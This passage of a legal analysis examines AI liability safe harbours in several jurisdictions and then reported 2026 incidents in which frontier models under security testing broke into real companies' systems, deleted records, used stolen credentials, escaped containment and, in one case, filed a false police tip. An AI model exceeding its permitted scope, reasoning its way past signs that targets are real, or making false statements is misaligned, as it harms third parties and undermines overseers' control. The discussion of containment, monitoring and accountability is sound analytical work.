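Before certifying a product, officials review its design and decide whether it will work as intended and is safe. The protection therefore depends on an outside review and on the seller's honesty with the reviewers. A developer that hid a failed test from the reviewers, as the developer in Case 4 might, would risk losing its defence. The developer in Case 3 would keep its defence if the officials never noticed that a test was missing.

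The Act applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security has declared an act of terrorism. In 2018, MGM Resorts sued to establish that the Act barred claims over the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, because the department had certified the services of MGM's security contractor. The Secretary had made no such declaration, and MGM settled with the victims for about $800 million before any court decided whether the Act applied. The hospital accident would not qualify because it was not an attack.

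### Britain's attempt to define responsible innovation

British legislators tried to separate good-faith innovation from negligence more directly. Lord Saatchi, whose wife had died of cancer, believed that fear of lawsuits was discouraging doctors from trying new treatments. Under his Medical Innovation Bill, doctors would not have been negligent in departing from accepted treatments if they made that decision "responsibly". They would have had to obtain the views of at least one suitably qualified colleague, take full account of them, consider the risks and the patient's wishes, and record the decision. Protection therefore depended on how doctors reached the decision, not on whether the treatment itself was reasonable.

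Critics replied that English law already protected doctors if a responsible body of medical opinion supported their treatment. They also worried that a doctor could find one sympathetic colleague and then try a treatment most experts would reject. Peers amended the bill so that a doctor had to weigh colleagues' views as "any responsible doctor" would, which restored much of the ordinary negligence standard.

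The House of Lords passed the bill in January 2015, but it stalled in the Commons. The MP Chris Heaton-Harris revived the idea in a new bill, but MPs removed its negligence provisions in January 2016. The resulting Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 does little more than let the government create a database of innovative treatments.

A similar law for AI would have the same problem. A developer could consult an outside tester, record its reasons and release the agent. If courts could examine only that process, good paperwork would protect the developer in Case 3. If they could also ask whether a responsible developer would have made the same decision, they would be applying negligence law again, and the statute would give developers little extra certainty.

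### California's retreat from immunity

California's SB 813 originally proposed near-total immunity but was eventually reduced to a rule about evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This would have protected the developer in Case 3 and perhaps the one in Case 4, because releasing an agent despite a failed test is not the same as intending to hurt people.

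The defence would also have covered companies that used certified AI. The committee's analysts imagined a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, put the vehicles on public roads anyway and killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

At the April 2025 hearing, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace this defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Under the amended bill, as described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This protection was weaker than it sounds, because a negligence claimant already has to prove a breach. The presumption would have mattered most to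 claimants who had only the malfunction as evidence or could not find an expert.

The bill summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer included even the presumption. The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says that it takes effect on 1 January. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, and developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an auditor's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

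An audit can therefore help either side. A thorough audit would support the developer in Case 2, and an audit that found the failure in Case 4 would help the patients. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued for roughly this approach in 2025, saying that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, so the developer in Case 1 could still argue that nobody could have anticipated the failure.

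### Illinois and harm on a large scale

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would have done almost the opposite. A frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The protocol would have had to summarise how the developer tested for such harms, what results would make it act and how it would monitor models that it ran itself. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these.

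A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. This last category protected developers in exactly the situation where AB 316 denies them a defence.

Suppose the hospital accident killed 40 patients and seriously injured 300. That is too few for strict liability under the Future of Life Institute's model bill for catastrophic harm, but the combined total of 340 is high enough for immunity in Illinois. If the agent had injured only 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, ordinary negligence law would have applied. A careless developer could therefore have been better off after the larger accident. Because immunity also requires a crime,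 the developer would have wanted to show that its agent had behaved like a criminal, while the patients would have called the shutdown an innocent mistake.

To qualify for immunity, the developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. If researchers documented a new type of failure three months later, the developer could have done nothing and kept its immunity, unless a court found that inaction reckless. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, by contrast, the developer would probably lose its development-risk defence because of that research.

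OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). OpenAI said that such laws reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI may be sincere, but a liability shield is also worth money to a developer, and opposing one can improve a company's reputation, so neither company's position is good evidence of what the bill would have done. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

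Illinois senators never voted on SB 3444. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the bill's return to a procedural committee on 22 May, and it will lapse when the legislative session ends in January 2027. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which gives injured people no new right to sue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes SB 315 as requiring annual outside audits of large developers.

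### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, would give developers immunity from civil liability for their AI's errors, but only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a technical description of the product, called a model card, and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

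The theory is that a well-informed professional can check the output and take responsibility for it. The bill probably would not apply to the hospital accident, because no doctor was using the maintenance agent to treat the patients. But the four cases can also apply to a diagnostic model that misses a dangerous illness.

In Case 3, the developer doesn't know about the failure because it skipped the test, so it has nothing to disclose. It would probably keep its immunity, although the bill requires its model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its competitors. In Case 4, the developer hides a known failure, which breaks the conditions for immunity. The bill therefore rewards developers for disclosing the failures they know about but gives them little reason to look for others. Shavell identified the same problem in negligence rules that cover only known dangers.

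A developer that discovers a serious new failure after release would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. A patient injured on the twentieth day could recover nothing from the developer unless it had been reckless, though she might still have a claim against her doctor.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, who sponsored the RISE Act, denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity". That is accurate because the immunity is conditional, but a developer that met the conditions would escape liability for ordinary negligence. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows the bill still in committee.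 The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Proposals in Congress to extend liability

By autumn 2026, several members of Congress wanted to extend developers' liability rather than limit it. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to impose such liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this issue.

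The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by US senators, would amend the main federal law against computer hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes the bill's separate tests for developers and operators in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

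The test for developers is close to negligence, so the developer in Case 3 could face criminal charges for ordinary carelessness if its agent hacked someone. Prosecutors usually have to prove more than carelessness for serious crimes, and the threat of prison could make engineers reluctant to write down their doubts. The bill might not cover the hospital accident, because the client had given the agent access to the network.

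Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which focuses on compensation, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Those third parties would include people like the hospital's patients. The bill was still a draft when Trahan announced it on 7 October. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

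Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear what the duty would cover and who could enforce it. If it covered only a developer's goals, an honest but careless company might satisfy it. If only the government could enforce it and the bill overrode state liability rules, victims could lose more than they gained.

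Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The terms reported in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cover when the government may stop a model but do not address who pays for an accident. The Commerce Department could seek a court order against a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one of three specified ways. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which could weaken lawsuits by leaving claimants with less evidence.

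A House discussion draft from June 2026 would also override state laws on AI development, but Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that it would leave common-law remedies in place. Plaintiffs could therefore still bring ordinary negligence claims.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for this purpose. If liability replaces regulation, immunity becomes harder to justify, because a shielded developer might face no effective legal pressure from either.

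### Certainty and candour against unpaid victims

A good argument for safe harbours is that a published standard gives developers a definite target, so they do not have to guess what a jury will demand. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the early version of SB 813 for its predictability but cautioned lawmakers about who would certify that a company was making a good-faith effort.

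Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests a safe harbour for companies that follow best practices set by the industry or a standards body. A startup with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance, which it could not do if they were mandatory. Ball accepts that courts might gradually weaken this protection. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 said that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency could.

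The argument about candour is also plausible, since a frank memo can hurt even a careful developer in court. A company might publish more if it knew an honest report would not be used against it, and its competitors could learn from its failures. But this works only if the law requires the company to look for problems, because immunity that depends on publishing known failures is otherwise most valuable to a company that knows of very few.

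The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 contains the strongest objections to certification. A certified developer has less reason to watch for new dangers and may come to treat safety as a checklist. Certifiers may also lower their standards to compete for customers. Fathom, the policy group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier, which gave it an interest in the outcome but does not prove its arguments wrong.

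The risk of outdated standards is particularly serious for frontier AI. A list of required tests written in January may not cover a failure that researchers discover in June, yet a developer that has run every listed test would be protected against claims over that failure. Frequent updates would reduce this problem, but also the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive.

Experience in medicine suggests that both sides may exaggerate the effect of a modest safe harbour. In 2014, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and estimated that protecting doctors who had followed clinical guidelines would have changed the result in only about 1 per cent of them. The broad shields first proposed in California and Illinois would have mattered much more, because they would have applied whether or not the developer had taken proper care towards the particular victim.

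Victims have the most to lose from immunity. A reader replying to Ball's essay pointed out that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer, so somebody has to decide which of them bears the loss. If a careless developer is immune, the bystander bears it, though she could not have prevented the mistake. Ball had also proposed that AI systems negotiate detailed contracts about risk, and that companies taking part be shielded from lawsuits. He would allow those contracts to compensate bystanders, but the hospital's patients would have no say in the terms.

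Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested compulsory insurance as a better step than the Illinois shield, because it would encourage insurers to work out how large the risks are. Legislators could combine this with a limit on liability, as the SAFETY Act does. If every developer had to carry $500 million in cover and owed nothing beyond that, the patients in Cases 3 and 4 could collect at least part of their losses even from a company close to bankruptcy. The patients in Cases 1 and 2 would often still receive nothing, because the insurer would have to pay only if they could prove the developer was at fault.

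## The 2026 testing incidents under each rule

The hospital accident is hypothetical, but in 2026 several frontier developers had to explain real failures with some of the same features. Their models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. No physical injuries are known. No court has ruled on the incidents, so the arguments on both sides are untested.

### What happened

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. A misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside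 testing firm, had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In a September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January, and said that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records.

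Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

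Another incident involved a false police tip rather than hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay unacceptable.

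### The human set-up and the model's behaviour

A court would need to separate what people did when they set up a test from what the model did once it was running. The open connection was a human mistake. Misconfigured networks are common, and a model that is trying to break into computers should obviously be kept off the internet. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

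Anthropic largely accepts this. In July, it listed measures that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence where it needed several.

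The models' behaviour is harder to classify. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had revised this view. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident while making it clearer that the internet was real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

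"Recklessness" in that report means a model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. Legal recklessness depends on the developer's state of mind, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. If so, these incidents differ from Case 4, in which the developer knew about the failure and released the agent anyway.

The incidents do not fit Case 1 well either. Anthropic says it had already described milder forms of both behaviours in the reports it publishes with new models. An earlier model, for example, had searched for users' credentials without being asked to. The company could reply that nothing it had seen was this severe and that its pre-release audits gave no warning. But courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and harm done by a model to finish its task was already a known type.

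Anthropic's change of mind could affect its legal position. If the incidents were operational failures, ordinary precautions would have prevented them, which makes a breach easier to prove. If the models' tendencies largely caused the incidents, Anthropic can argue that nobody yet knows how to remove those tendencies. That argument helps Anthropic answer a complaint about training, but it also makes reliable containment more important.

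In the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. An agent that performs tasks on random websites will eventually reach a form where a false entry could do harm, so the danger was foreseeable even if nobody had imagined a false homicide tip.

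### What the missing precautions would have cost

Some of the missing precautions would have taken very little effort. None of the four prompts told Claude which systems it could attack, which a few sentences would have fixed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be wrong.

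Such an instruction would have been more useful in some incidents than in others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so the company it entered has good evidence that a clear instruction would have prevented the harm. The evidence is weaker for Mythos 5, which ignored similar hints. Its victims have a stronger argument based on the open connection, since Anthropic itself believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

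Live monitoring costs more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. If each had used $100 of computing, monitoring them all at that rate would have cost about $2.8 million. Even if monitoring had stopped all three incidents, it would have been worth its cost only if they caused an average of more than $940,000 of harm each. Checking the network connections, at an assumed cost of $200,000, would have been worthwhile if the average harm exceeded about $67,000, and would have left much less harm for monitoring to prevent.

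These calculations use the number of incidents that happened, which nobody knew beforehand. A jury would have to consider how likely such incidents seemed in early 2026.

A claimant could also argue that Anthropic should have tested for this behaviour, and that the incident therefore resembles Case 3, in which an affordable test would have found the failure. The company has since built a simulated exercise with a misconfigured network and no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing the problem. But Anthropic designed the exercise after the incident, and a test is much easier to invent once somebody knows what to look for. The company says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

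Anthropic is harder to fault for turning off its usual safeguards. They would have blocked the three main intrusions, but these tests are meant to measure what a model can do without them. A developer can reasonably remove them if it makes sure the test is sealed, and Anthropic says such testing is safe only when it is sealed.

### Whether a second incident is judged more strictly

The legal standard is the same for a second incident, but it usually requires more care because a reasonable developer would now think the danger more likely. Suppose an engineer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a testing programme will cause a $5 million intrusion. An independent network check that removes this risk costs $50,000 but saves only $5,000 on average, so it is not worth the cost. If the engineer raises the estimate to 1 in 20 after a competitor reports an intrusion, the same check saves $250,000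 on average, and leaving it out is negligent.

English cricket cases show the same effect. The club in Bolton v Stone won because balls had rarely reached the road. In Miller v Jackson (1977), balls had repeatedly landed on neighbouring property, and the Court of Appeal found the club negligent but refused to order it to stop playing.

American courts generally admit evidence of earlier incidents to prove that a defendant had notice of a danger, if the incidents were similar enough. Lawyers would argue about whether the 2026 incidents meet that requirement. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. A claimant would describe both as cases of a model under test reaching real systems, which would mean that every frontier developer had notice from 21 July 2026 at the latest.

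The Philadelphia tip came three days before that date. Anthropic's four intrusions also happened before its review began on 23 July, so the company can say it had no warning when they happened. But its logs contained evidence of the January intrusion. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, and that it found three of the intrusions within a day of starting to look. A claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have looked sooner and learned about the January intrusion before the later ones happened. Anthropic could reply that even its July search missed the January intrusion.

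The delay in reporting the tip is harder to excuse, because by late September Anthropic had known for two months that its models could cause trouble during tests. By 9 September, it had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. If the run that produced the tip was among them, the company would have to explain why nobody noticed it. The search could plausibly have missed it because it was looking for break-ins rather than false statements.

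Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the tip, also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company says the known cases had minimal impact. Any case that happened after July would be harder to defend in court.

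OpenAI provides a clearer example of a second incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Then, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter controlling which addresses it could look up, and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping the model also failed. If the model had injured anyone, the claimant could easily prove that OpenAI knew its models might escape. She would probably concentrate on whether it had tested the stop mechanism. OpenAI could use its August work on its defences as evidence of care, since reasonable precautions can fail.

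### Arguments under each rule

A victim suing Anthropic for negligence over one of its intrusions could probably make a good case for breach of duty but would have more trouble with damage. The known losses are stolen credentials, exposed data and deleted records, and there were presumably cleanup costs too. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether deleting data counts as damage to property. A claim for interference with computers might face a similar problem in California, where the state supreme court held in Intel v. Hamidi (2003) that unwanted emails did not support such a claim unless they damaged the computers or impaired their operation. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove if nobody at the company knew the model had left the test.

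Anthropic could try to blame Irregular for the misconfiguration. Under American law, a company is often not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it remains liable for its own. Anthropic wrote the prompts and could have checked the connection. It described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a jury could find both at fault.

Anthropic might also argue that it followed industry practice, since OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar incidents. That is weak evidence of reasonable care, because all four companies may have been slow to adopt an available precaution, like the tugboat owners in The T.J. Hooper.

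Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would fit these intrusions better than it fits the hospital accident. It can be triggered by conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and breaking into a stranger's computer often is. Anthropic could reply that a human tester who honestly believed the target was simulated would lack criminal intent. That reply is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise.

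Product liability may not cover the intrusions because Anthropic was testing its models, not selling them. Even if Anthropic also sells a model, the version it tested lacked the safeguards that customers receive. The European Union's new directive applies to products that a company makes for its own use, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help the organisations whose systems the models entered.

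Rylands v Fletcher is a close precedent for holding Anthropic strictly liable. Like the mill owner in that case, Anthropic relied on a contractor and did not know about the opening through which the danger escaped. But the modern American rule normally requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and these intrusions caused no known physical harm. Anthropic could also argue that negligence law is enough because careful isolation would have removed the danger. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. That is better evidence of a risk that remains despite reasonable care, although OpenAI could argue that more layers of protection would have contained the models.

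The Philadelphia tip probably supports no claim for damages under any of these rules, because it never reached investigators. If they had arrested an innocent person because of the tip, that person could have argued that a false accusation was a foreseeable result of letting an agent submit forms. The police's decision to act on an anonymous tip would have complicated causation.

### What the later safety steps show

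Anthropic has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and it now requires testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. In October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Claimants could use these improvements mainly to rebut an argument that a precaution was not feasible. Anthropic would find that argument difficult to make because it has published a list of measures that could have prevented the intrusions.

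OpenAI's response matters more to the dispute over whether a court can find a release, or a failure to wait, negligent. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it says frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

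These decisions support Ramakrishnan's view that choosing when to train or release a model is part of taking care. A developer that told a court that waiting was impossible would have to explain why OpenAI was able to wait. But an 11-day pause after a specific incident does not prove that a six-month delay would have been reasonable without such an incident. Courts should also hesitate to treat OpenAI's response as the minimum for every developer, since that would give companies a reason not to pause.

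### Whether a developer could know its own risk

On 20 October, METR, which evaluates AI models, published an outside review relevant to what Anthropic could have known. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

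Anthropic could use this review to argue that nobody had a reliable way to measure the danger, the developer's position in Case 2. A claimant would reply that if a company cannot measure how its models will behave, it has more reason to contain and watch them. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A claimant would seek those examples in discovery.

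The review is limited as evidence about the intrusions because it concerned catastrophic harm rather than the particular break-in at issue in a negligence claim. It also appeared after the incidents, so it cannot by itself prove what Anthropic should have known when they happened. It would be more useful against a developer that relied on similarly weak evidence in 2027.

### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

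None of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered appears to have sued. The two that Anthropic reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions before it contacted them, so without its disclosure they might never have known they had a claim. Their losses may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, or the companies may settle privately.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is conducting the main public inquiry, which Walker (2026) reported on in September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The agency has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively". On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in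 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that a company broke the law.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles Hand's formula. A statement can be deceptive even if the company believed it, so good faith would not necessarily protect a developer that had overstated how securely it tested its models. In such a case, the agency would compare the developer's public claims with its internal records.

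Victims might not receive any money even if the FTC wins its case. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not obtain refunds under the provision it usually uses to seek court injunctions. The FTC has other ways to seek money, but they are slower or narrower.
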